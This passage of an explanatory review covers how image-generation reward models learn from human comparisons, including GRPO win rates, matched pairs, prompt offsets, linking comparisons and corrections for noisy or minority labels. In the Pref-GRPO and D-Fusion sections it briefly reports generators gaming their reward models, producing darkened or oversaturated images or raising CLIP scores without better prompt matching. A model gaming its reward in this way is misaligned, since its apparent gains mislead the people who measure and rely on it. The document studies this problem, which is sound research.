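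Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether separate questions produce less biased answers. Annotators gave all four ratings on one screen, so a strong first impression could have influenced every rating, or the four boxes could have encouraged them to look for differences. A narrow question also doesn't necessarily prevent the halo effect, since Mannering and colleagues saw signs of it even when they asked about fidelity.

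Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of images without a separate reward model. In an evaluation reported in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), about 20 people compared images from a generator trained entirely on human labels with images from one that used AI labels for three-quarters of its data. They modestly favoured the first generator when asked for their general preference, but showed no clear difference when asked separately about visual quality and how well the images followed the prompt. The general question may have measured something that the other two missed. The three results may also differ by chance, since one clear result beside two unclear ones doesn't prove that the answers really differ.

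### Ranking within a group during training

The same cancellation happens when developers train a generator with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and a reward model scores them. Training then uses each image's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the average score of a prompt's images removes any amount that the reward model adds to all of them. If images for a hedgehog prompt always score 5 points higher than images for a teapot prompt, that difference has no effect on training.

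Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the scores are close together. Four images with scores of 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299 get advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, the same as four images with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*, because a meaningless gap in scores can affect the generator's training as much as a real difference in quality.

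Their method replaces the scores with win rates. A second kind of reward model, which looks at two images together and picks one, compares every pair in a group of G images. The reward for image i is

wᵢ = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1)

An image's Borda count within its group, the fraction of the other images it beats, replaces the score in the formula for the advantage. An image that beats five of the seven others in a group of eight gets 5/7, or 0.71.

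Win rates remove any reward for winning by a larger margin. Once an oversaturated image beats the rest of its group, it gains nothing from still stronger colours. With ordinary scores, by contrast, an image that stands far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.6. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates solve the problem because they spread out between 0 and 1, but this explanation is incomplete because the formula still divides by the standard deviation. If the comparisons put eight images in a consistent order, the best one always gets an advantage of about 1.5, even if all eight are almost identical.

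The researchers trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with several rewards, using groups of eight images that started from the same noise. They tested the results on UniGenBench, where Gemini checks whether images meet specific requirements of the prompt, and on GenEval, an older test of objects, colours and positions.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
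| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores, turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| The same, with 10% of outcomes flipped | 67.9 | 70.1 |

The fourth row is the most informative test of the formula because it uses the same reward model as the third. Switching from scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench. Switching to the pairwise model added another 5.1, so most of the improvement on this test came from changing the reward model. Wang and colleagues give more weight to the images than to the benchmark scores. Training on UnifiedReward scores had made the images unnaturally dark, and using win rates from the same scores greatly reduced the darkening. The new formula seems to have helped more with reward hacking than with following prompts.

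Randomly flipping a tenth of the outcomes did little damage, as we would expect when the reward model compares every pair in a group equally often.

Ranking within one frame doesn't remove a consistent bias in the reward model. Wang and colleagues describe win rates as robust to small biases, and this holds when the better image leads by more than the bias. But if two hedgehog images are equally good and the model slightly overrates glossy fur, the one with glossier fur wins every time. The HPSv2 run also compared images only with others for the same prompt, yet its images became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps.

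Comparing every pair takes more computation than using ordinary scores. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16.

### Do matched pairs train better models?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by collecting people's choices on both matched and mismatched image pairs and training the same reward model on each set. The closest evidence comes from two studies that used DPO to train generators on pairs that people hadn't labelled.

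In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve spelling in generated images. They asked Google's Imagen 3 for wide pictures of two panels with the same background, one containing a correctly spelt word (such as "TASTE") and the other a misspelling ("TASTN"). They cut each picture in half to get a winner and a loser, and trained the image generator SDXL on 300 such pairs. For comparison, they also trained it on pairs with different backgrounds. They then used text-recognition software to count the errors in images generated from 2,000 new prompts.

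| Training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.722 |
| Winning images only | 0.721 |
| Pairs with different backgrounds | 0.745 |
| Pairs with the same background | 0.646 |

Training on the mismatched pairs left the generator slightly worse at spelling than before. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to how DPO adjusts the generator's weights, pushing it toward the winning image and away from the losing one. When only the letters differ, these pushes nearly cancel everywhere else in the image, so almost all of the change concerns the letters. If the backgrounds also differ, the generator learns to imitate the winners' backgrounds too, which have nothing to do with spelling.

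A similar cancellation occurs in a simple reward model that adds up weighted features. Suppose the winning hedgehog has one more hat than the loser and glossier fur. A click for it raises the weights on both hats and gloss. If both images are equally glossy, only the weight on hats changes. A large, varied dataset can separate the two features, because some images will have more hats and less gloss, but this takes many pairs if the features usually go together.

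The labels in this experiment were correct by construction, so no judge's purpose, habits or reading of the question could affect them. The result is therefore good evidence that irrelevant differences between images make learning harder, but not that matching reduces the bias in people's choices. Spelling is also unusually easy to isolate. Making two images that differ only in mood would be much harder.

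Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025), in *D-Fusion*, tried matched pairs with more varied prompts, such as an animal driving a car or one object above another. They started with two images for the same prompt, one that followed it well and one that followed it badly. From these they made a third image, which kept the general appearance of the bad image but copied the requested content from the good one. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to prefer this third image to the bad one. With ordinary pairs, it can be hard to say which image is better. For the prompt "a monkey eating a sandwich", one image might show only the monkey and the other only the sandwich.

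On new prompts, training on matched pairs raised the average prompt-matching score about four times as much as training on ordinary pairs, but both gains were tiny. For prompts about animals, the score was 0.3725 before training, 0.3733 after training on ordinary pairs and 0.3758 after training on matched ones. The scores came from CLIP, which had also supplied the training labels, so the generator may partly have learned to raise CLIP's score without matching the prompt better. In a separate test, 22 people more often chose the images from the generator trained on matched pairs as the best fit for the prompt.

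## When are comparisons across frames needed?

Comparisons within one frame show which of two hedgehogs people prefer, but not how either hedgehog compares with a teapot made for another prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two hedgehogs scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and two teapots scores of 2.0 and 1.0. A team that keeps every image scoring above 1.5 would keep only the first teapot. Adding 3 to both hedgehog scores leaves the first hedgehog's chance of beating the second at 73%, so the new scores fit people's choices exactly as well as the old ones. But the team would now keep both hedgehogs too.

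Every prompt can have an offset like this, which the reward model adds to the scores of all that prompt's images. Like the frame constant, it cancels within a frame. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on the offsets, so training on pairs from the same prompt leaves them undetermined.

### Where the offset comes from

A trained network still gives each prompt some offset. In a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of the image and the prompt, the prompt's length is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels and no click ever changes its weight. Clicks can change the weight on glossy fur, because one image in a pair may be glossier than the other. The model then applies that weight to every prompt, so a prompt whose images are all glossy gets higher scores on average. In a large network these features mix, and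 the offsets depend on the architecture, the starting weights and how training on other prompts changed the shared weights.

Offsets that arise this way can still be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated language-model responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For each model, they pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest model scores. The kept responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's average model score, estimated from a separate set of responses. This didn't change the order within each prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a model trained only on pairwise choices, so its offsets evidently contained some information about which prompts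 had better responses.

But developers can't rely on this. In a related dataset, HelpSteer2, people's ratings hardly varied from prompt to prompt, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Part of that increase may be real, since the responses came from different sources.

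### Which uses need a common scale

| Use of the score | Does the offset matter? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best image for one prompt | No, it raises every candidate equally |
| Training on each image's score minus its group's average | No, the subtraction removes it |
| Ranking generators by average score on the same prompts | No, every generator gets the same offsets |
| Ranking generators tested on different prompts | Yes |
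| Filtering a mixed dataset with one cut-off | Yes |
| Taking the lowest of several reward models' scores | Yes |

Group-relative training is especially safe from the offsets that prompts add to scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a method that averages each response's scores under two different prompts, and both prompts' offsets still cancel.

The last row of the table is less obvious. Developers sometimes combine several reward models by taking the lowest score, so that one model's mistakenly high score can't decide the result. Suppose one model scores images A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so B wins. If we add 3 to both of the second model's scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and A wins. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) prevents this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores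 in each training pair toward a sum of zero. This gives the models a common zero point, but only by convention. The scores for two terrible images under one prompt and two excellent images under another would both average about zero, so the penalty doesn't help with filtering a dataset.

A team could avoid offsets by keeping the best 30% of images for each prompt, but it would then keep the best images from a bad set and throw away good images from a good set.

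### Linking the frames

To learn an offset from people's choices, a team needs linking comparisons, in which the two images come from different frames. The comparisons form a graph in which each image is a point and a line joins any two images that people have compared. If the lines connect all the images, directly or through other images, the choices can place them all on one scale. Otherwise, the graph splits into separate pieces, each with its own undetermined offset.

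Suppose hedgehog A's reward is 1.0 higher than hedgehog B's, and teapot T's is 0.5 higher than teapot U's. If 62% of people choose T over A, then T's reward is 0.5 higher than A's. If we set B's reward to 0, A and U are both at 1.0 and T is at 1.5. Comparing one hedgehog with one teapot is therefore enough to work out how every hedgehog compares with every teapot.

Using a single link also makes all of those results depend on one pair. If A does unusually well against teapots for a reason specific to A, every teapot's score ends up too low. A second link, between B and U, provides a check. The scores imply that B should beat U 27% of the time. If B wins half the time instead, a single offset doesn't describe people's choices well.

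The linked images should be fairly close in quality. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn that if everyone picks the same image, the difference in quality between the two can't be estimated reliably. Linking an excellent image of a teapot to a very poor image of a hedgehog would therefore be a bad choice.

Ratings can also set the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one reward model to match each prompt's average rating and another to match only the rating differences within prompts. On a pool of new prompts, the first model selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the second model's selections, even though the second was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%). But ratings need links too if their scale drifts. According to Pérez-Ortiz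 and Mantiuk, the creators of the LIVE image-quality dataset collected ratings in seven sessions, each covering a single type of distortion, which produced seven different scales. To align the scales, the dataset's creators had to run eight more experiments in which people judged some of the images again.

### A study in two stages

*Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (Deng, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) includes linking comparisons in its design. A style-transfer program takes a content image, such as a photograph of a barn, and redraws it in the style of another image, such as a Rembrandt portrait. The researchers combined six content images, 12 styles and 12 methods, which gave 864 results.

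In the first stage, people compared two methods' results for the same content and style. These 17,568 votes left the graph in 72 separate pieces, one for each combination of content and style. In the second stage, people compared results from different combinations, each shown with its own content and style images. Another 17,040 votes connected all 864 results in one graph.

In both stages, the researchers asked people which result looked more like an ideal combination of its content and style, which captured the style better, and which preserved the content better. They deliberately didn't ask which image was more appealing, because people might answer according to their favourite colours or subjects. The wording matters most in the second stage, because it determines what the offset means. If people choose the image that better fulfils its own prompt, a high offset means that the generator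 handled that prompt well. But if they choose the image they like more, the offset also includes how much they like the prompt's subject, such as teapots.

### From votes to one ranking

Deng and colleagues turned the votes into scores with Rank Centrality, a method from Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012). It imagines a walker who moves from image to image along the lines of the graph. The chance of stepping from image i to image j is

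P(i → j) = (1/d) × (share of comparisons between i and j that j won)

where d is the largest number of opponents that any image has. Otherwise the walker stays put. The walker tends to move toward winners, and an image's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Beating a strong image is worth more than beating a weak one, because the walker visits strong images more often.

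If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, these shares are proportional to the images' strengths π. The walker then steps from A to B exactly as often as from B to A, since

π(A) × π(B) / (π(A) + π(B)) = π(B) × π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

In the example with two hedgehogs and two teapots, the walker spends 41% of the time at T, 25% each at A and U, and 9% at B. Without the link between A and T, a walker who started among the hedgehogs would never reach a teapot, and the scores would depend on the starting point.

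A simple win share would not work as well when judges compare only some of the pairs, because an image could score well just by facing weak opponents. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues, this error remained no matter how many times judges compared each pair, whereas Rank Centrality was as accurate as a standard Bradley–Terry fit. They also show that a connected graph isn't enough for precise scores. Their bound on the error grows when the graph has bottlenecks, such as two large groups joined by a single link, so it is better to spread the links widely.

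Rank Centrality has a drawback in this two-stage design. It uses each pair's share of wins, so a pair with one vote counts as much as a pair with four. Each result had about 45 opponents on average, and at most 11 of them shared its content and style. About three-quarters of the walker's possible steps therefore depend on second-stage votes, even when the aim is to rank two results for the same barn and the same Rembrandt.

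Deng and colleagues used the combined ranking for a test that the first stage alone could not support. They trained a program to predict the scores, leaving out one method at a time, and checked whether it could correctly rank that method's 72 results, each with a different combination of content and style. The program's rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, compared with 0.36 for the best existing measure of overall quality.

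### The case for comparing across prompts

So far, comparisons across prompts have only served to link frames. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that such comparisons can make better training data in general, even for a reward model that will only choose between responses to the same prompt.

They assume that judges make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. Responses to different prompts differ more on average, because some prompts get better responses than others. If quality varies as much between prompts as within them, the judges in one of their examples would label 67.5% of pairs from the same prompt correctly, and about 72.5% of pairs from different prompts. They prove that comparing across prompts never lowers average label accuracy under two conditions. The quality scores for each prompt must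 follow the same symmetric, single-peaked curve, apart from its centre and width, and judges' accuracy must rise more and more slowly as the difference in quality grows.

They tested this with responses from six language models to prompts about being helpful or harmless. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true quality and used them to label the better response in each pair, adding errors that were more common when two scores were close. They then trained new reward models on 40,000 pairs, with the two responses in each pair coming either from the same prompt or from random prompts, and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training on pairs from random prompts led to better picks.

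The advantage of comparing across prompts depended on how similar the same-prompt responses were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts helped much less.

### Would it work with people and images?

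The simulated judge found it no harder to compare responses to different prompts than responses to the same one, as long as the difference in scores was the same. People seem to find it harder. Deng and colleagues had additional people repeat some of the comparisons in each stage, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

| Question | Same content and style | Different content and style |
|---|---|---|
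| Which preserves the content better? | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Which captures the style better? | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Which is the better combination? | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Agreement fell on all three questions in the second stage, although it should have risen if larger differences in quality were all that mattered. This isn't a direct test of the theory, because people also had six images to look at instead of four. Gao and colleagues expected the difficulty to disappear when one photograph is much more damaged than the other, whatever the two show. But such pairs are the least useful for measuring distances.

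The simulation may also exaggerate how much quality differs between prompts. It used a reward model as the judge, and reward models' scores can vary from prompt to prompt much more than people's ratings do, as they did on HelpSteer2. If people see little difference in quality between prompts, comparing responses across prompts won't make the better one much easier to spot.

Finally, the simulated errors never favoured a particular subject, whereas people may like hedgehogs more than teapots. Sun and colleagues' results for the best and worst responses suggest that a safer way to get clear differences is to pair a strong generator's image with a weak generator's image for the same hedgehog prompt.

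## Can context be modelled or corrected after the labels are collected?

Researchers have to plan matched frames and linking comparisons before anyone clicks. But developers already have millions of choices, most of them with no record of the purpose behind them. They can still change how they train on those choices, and the available methods fall into four groups:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can fix | What it leaves in place |
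|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the context | A record of the context, or enough choices per user to infer it | Mixed purposes and tastes | Influences nobody recorded |
| Predict a spread of scores | Comparisons with many different opponents | Overconfident scores for images that divide people | A bias that all judges share |
| Correct for flipped labels | A known error rate that is the same for every pair | Random slips | Anything that favours one kind of image |
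| Filter or reweight pairs | A reliable guide to which labels are wrong | Errors the guide can detect | The guide's own biases |

### Telling the model about the context

If hidden context causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to make the context explicit. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the reward model's task into choosing a context and then judging within it. They worked with written answers, where the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor.

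For a hedgehog picture, the model would first decide whether the user wants a T-shirt or a wallpaper, then compare the images for that use. Pitis and colleagues show that the total error in one image's lead over another is at most the sum of two parts:

- the error in the estimated lead for the true purpose;
- the difference between the model's estimates for the true purpose and the guessed one.

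Suppose the cartoon's true lead over the watercolour is 1.1 on T-shirts, and the model estimates a lead of 0.9 for T-shirts and −0.5 for wallpaper. If the user wants a T-shirt and the model guesses this, the error is 0.2. If it guesses wallpaper, the second part of the error adds 1.4, for a total of 1.6. In this example, guessing the wrong purpose adds much more error than misjudging the lead for the right one.

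A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which answer is better, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context names the preferred answer, so judging is trivial and all the difficulty is in guessing the context. Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators could spend some of their time specifying contexts instead of ranking more answers to ambiguous prompts.

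Supplying the context helps only if the model uses it. To test this, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in pairs. Each pair has the same two answers but different contexts, and the change in context reverses which answer is better. A model that doesn't use the context therefore gets exactly half of the examples right. Existing models did better with the added context but sometimes failed to use part of it. A fairly small model fine-tuned on such examples used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. However, the researchers designed the examples so that the context made the right answer clear, and real purposes are often vaguer.

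Separate scores for each context also let developers decide how to combine them, instead of accepting the Borda count. They could average the scores across purposes, for example, but this assumes that people choose equally consistently for every purpose, because the Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer one image from how consistently they choose it. If T-shirt buyers click more carelessly than phone owners, their preferences will look weaker than they are.

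Developers should treat framing effects differently from purposes. The reward model needs the purpose as an input both in training and when it scores new images. If the software recorded which side each image was on, developers could include that information in training to account for the pull toward one side, then leave it out when scoring.

### One set of weights per user

Pick-a-Pic doesn't record what users wanted their images for, but it does record which choices came from the same user. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, used this to fit a separate reward for each person. They had an AI model label 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. They compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any image on each one. A user's reward for an image is a weighted sum of the 50 scores:

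user's weights = average weights + personal deviation

The researchers fit the weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the choices support a larger one, so someone with few recorded choices stays close to the average.

They tested this on 631 users, holding out 50 choices from each. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for a single shared set, so personal weights made about a quarter fewer errors. Accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from.

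Bai and colleagues then adjusted the starting noise of the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise each user's personal reward. GPT-5.5 judged the results in place of the users. After seeing ten of a user's past choices, it preferred the personalised images to the generator's ordinary ones 63.0% of the time. Scores for general quality hardly changed, so the images seem to have suited the users' profiles better without being better overall.

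Because these weights describe a person rather than a purpose, someone who makes T-shirts one week and wallpapers the next gets a single compromise between the two. The weights would also not separate taste from a lasting habit, such as always picking the brighter image without looking closely. Consecutive pairs in Pick-a-Pic often share an image, so if pairs from one session ended up in both the training and test sets, the test may overstate how well the weights work for new prompts.

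Other researchers can fit personal rewards only if a dataset shows which choices were made by the same person. HPDv2's labels are anonymous, so they don't show this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release each annotator's labels. It notes that HelpSteer2 at first provided only the average of several people's ratings but now includes the individual ratings.

### Predicting a spread of scores

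A model that knows neither the purpose nor the user can still estimate how much an image's value varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts an average value m and a spread s for each image, and the chance of a win is

P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The model is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated fluctuations, except that a network learns a separate spread for every image.

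We can't infer the spread from a single pair, because a 50–50 split could mean that two images are equally good to everyone or that they divide people. Comparisons with other images help to distinguish these cases. Suppose a watercolour hedgehog and a cartoon one both have an average value of 1, but their spreads are 0.5 and 3. They split 50–50 against each other. Against a dull picture with an average of −1 and a spread of 0.5, the watercolour wins more than 99% of the time, but the cartoon wins only 74%. An ordinary reward model would have to give the two hedgehogs equal scores to fit their even split, so it couldn't also fit their different results against the dull picture.

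The same predictions provide a summary for a whole dataset:

r² = variation in m / (variation in m + average of s²)

A low r² means that much of the variation in value comes from something that isn't in the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers. Judges had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture even though the model's input didn't include which instruction the judges had followed.

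A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels, gave r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data, with the combined data again lowest. But r² for the helpfulness data was 0.89 in the first version and 0.63 in the second, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how much hidden context one of them contains.

A wide spread also doesn't identify its cause, since mixed purposes, conflicting instructions and careless clicks can all produce one. A bias that every judge shares doesn't widen the spread. If the question's wording adds 2.0 to the value of every polished image, the average m rises by 2.0 and the spread s stays the same. The formula also treats the two images' values as independent, so it can't represent a cartoon that is worth more exactly when the watercolour is worth less. Pitis and colleagues object that such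 a model leaves the context implicit. A developer can learn from it that people disagree about the cartoon, but not whether the next user wants it.

One way to use the spread is to avoid risk. In another experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The second version preferred it 32.1% of the time when they scored answers by the average of the predicted distribution, but only 13.4% when they used a value near the bottom, and it was just as accurate at judging helpfulness. This caution makes sense for harmful answers, but with images it would penalise a bold cartoon that T-shirt buyers love and phone owners dislike.

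HPSv3 uses a similar idea. It predicts a normal curve of possible scores for each image, and its predicted chance of a win is the logistic formula averaged over both curves. Ma and colleagues compared this with the ordinary loss, using the same underlying network:

| Test set | Ordinary loss | Loss with a spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |
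| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |

The gain was largest on Pick-a-Pic, where users had their own unstated purposes. We would expect this if the spread helps most with inconsistent labels. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model predicts wide spreads for the images that people disagree about. HPDv3's agreement filter had also removed many of the pairs from which the model could have learned to do this.

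### Correcting for flipped labels

If labels are wrong at random and the developers know how often, they can correct the loss itself. *Provably Robust DPO* does this for language models trained directly on pairs, and the same correction works for reward models. With flip rate ε, it is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The two hedgehogs' scores differ by 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a click on A and 1.31 for a click on B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the judge really prefers A, the label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same loss a correct label would have given. The correction removes the effect of the flips on average, though it can't repair individual labels.

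A more common method, label smoothing, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This keeps the model from becoming too confident but doesn't undo the flips. If A's true share is 80% and flips have reduced it to 68%, the corrected loss brings the model's estimate back to 80%, while smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it further, to 61%.

The correction becomes less reliable as ε approaches 0.5. The researchers' limit on the error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 5 when ε is 0.4 and 50 when it is 0.49. The limit shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the limit for clean labels takes 25 times as many labels at 0.4 and 2,500 times as many at 0.49. At 0.5 the labels are coin flips that contain no information about preference, and the formula divides by zero.

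The formula assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, whichever image is better, but context bias violates this assumption. In the earlier example, a question that stressed polish reduced A's share from 59.9% to 47.7%. Correcting this for a flip rate of 20% gives (0.477 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 46%, which is further from A's true share. No constant flip rate below 50% can bring A's corrected share back above 50%, because random flips at such a rate never move a share past one half.

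We could describe this bias as flipped labels only by assuming that about a fifth of the votes for A became votes for B and that none changed the other way. Nobody could choose those rates without already knowing that the question favoured B. Tuning ε on held-out labels doesn't help, because those labels contain the same bias.

### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Another approach is to look for individual labels that seem wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, call these "minority" labels because they conflict with what most people would choose. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares several snapshots of the generator taken during training. A label looks suspicious if the snapshots contradict it or if their predictions vary a lot. With u as the product of these two measures, the label's weight in training is

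weight = 1 / (1 + k × u)

With k set to 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a label with u = 0.1 counts half as much as one with u = 0. The method also trains the generator more aggressively on labels that look reliable.

They first showed that wrong labels matter by flipping some of Pick-a-Pic's labels at random. Ordinary DPO had raised the generator's average ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.16. With 20% of labels flipped, it only reached 0.00, which is about half the gain. Adaptive-DPO reached 0.34 with the same flipped labels. They then compared training methods on the original labels:

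| Training | Average ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.15 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.16 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.20 |
| Winning images only | 0.31 |
| DPO after relabelling by majority vote | 0.32 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 |

The correction for random flips helped only slightly, which suggests that the conflicts in real labels aren't just random flips. The majority vote combined one vote from each of four scoring programs with one from the original user, so the programs could outvote the user.

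The scores in the table come from a reward model, which may favour what the majority prefers. Zhang and colleagues say that training on the winning images alone produced low-quality pictures, even though its score was almost twice that of ordinary DPO.

This kind of reweighting can make a context bias worse. If the question leads most judges to favour polish, the generator learns to favour it too. Labels from judges who weren't influenced by the question then look unreliable and get less weight.

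### Requiring several programs to agree

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) filters pairs with programs that score each image's beauty and how well it matches the prompt. The researchers wanted a reward model that could judge unfinished, noisy images. They reasoned that a winner is more likely to remain the better image after noise is added if it is better in every respect.

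In over 70% of Pick-a-Pic's pairs, the winner scored lower than the loser on beauty, on one measure of the match to the prompt, or on both. The researchers tried three filters, which all required the winner to match the prompt at least as well as the loser on two measures but differed in how much less beautiful it could be. The table shows how closely the trained reward model then followed each quality.

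| Filter | Pairs kept | Correlation with beauty | Correlation with match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 511,840 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Winner at least as beautiful | 101,573 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Winner up to 0.5 points less beautiful | 168,539 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Winner up to 1 point less beautiful | 201,885 | −0.12 | 0.45 |

All three filters start from the same users' choices but produce reward models that weigh the two qualities very differently. The researchers chose the middle filter because it balanced the qualities best, and it gave the generator its highest PickScore. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but it means that their threshold, as well as the users' votes, determines how much beauty counts. The filter also discards the choice of a user who deliberately picked a rough, gloomy hedgehog.

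### Using a small set of trusted labels

The methods so far look for errors without any labels known to be right. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* starts with a small set of human labels and uses it to correct a larger set of labels from an AI model. Its loss is

average loss on AI labels for all pairs + average of (loss on human label − loss on AI label) for the pairs people judged

Suppose the AI picks the more polished image in 70% of pairs, while people pick it in 50%. The pairs that people judged show this 20-percentage-point difference, and the second term subtracts it from the estimate for the whole dataset. This works no matter how biased the AI is, as long as people judged a random sample of the pairs. The AI's labels still help because they cover many more pairs.

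The researchers used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 AI labels. The AI labels matched people's choices 83% of the time on Pick-a-Pic. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a simple mix of the two sets gave a PickScore of 21.71. The corrected loss gave 21.91, about the same as training on 5,000 human labels (21.88). About 20 people also compared images from the corrected and simple-mix versions without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the visual quality of the corrected version's images in 57.3% of pairs (95% confidence interval 53.7% to 60.8%).

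This method can remove a consistent bias because it uses outside information about what the labels should have been. But it only makes the AI's labels more like the human ones, so if a question about polish influenced the people too, the corrected generator will learn their bias.

In principle, developers could use the same formula to correct old human labels. They would take a random sample of the old pairs, ask people to judge them again with a stated purpose and a neutral question, and use those answers as the trusted set. The experiments cover only AI labels, so we don't know how many new judgements this would take.

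### Is a minority label a mistake?

Zhang and colleagues say that minority labels include both mistakes and "valid but niche preferences". They give less weight to both because both make it harder for the generator to learn what most people like. In one of their examples, 25 people chose between two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred the left one. Halving the weight of the other seven votes would raise the left picture's share from 72% to 84%.

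Research on text labels mostly supports keeping annotators' disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that people may disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they hold different values, so the way developers combine labels determines which interpretations a model can learn. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), on labelling hate speech, cites an argument that the majority can be consistently wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. Something similar could happen with images if most judges don't notice that a guide dog looks implausible, though it would be obvious to someone who uses one.

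*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested five ways of handling disagreement when training language models to be less toxic:

| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Picked one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Required full consensus | −0.039 |

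Majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating at random, so it apparently discarded most of the information in the other ratings. Requiring consensus may have done badly partly because it left less training data. The results also concern toxicity in text, where dissenting raters may have noticed a real harm. Dissenting choices between images may be less informative.

Some of Pick-a-Pic's labels look like plain mistakes. For a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, Zhang and colleagues show a winner that they consider obviously worse than the loser in quality or in its match to the prompt. But Bai and colleagues could predict users' choices much better when they knew each user's earlier ones, so some of the disagreement between users reflects lasting personal taste, as it did among the designers whom Peng and colleagues studied.

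Whether to suppress minority labels therefore depends partly on what information the generator will have about its users. If it has to make the same kind of picture for everyone who types "a hedgehog", giving minority labels less weight will please more people but serve the rest worse. If it is told who the user is or what the picture is for, it can learn from both groups' labels. *Hidden Consensus* warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can end up choosing a single answer when several are acceptable. When the purpose isn't given, the generator could offer both a bold cartoon and a quiet watercolour.
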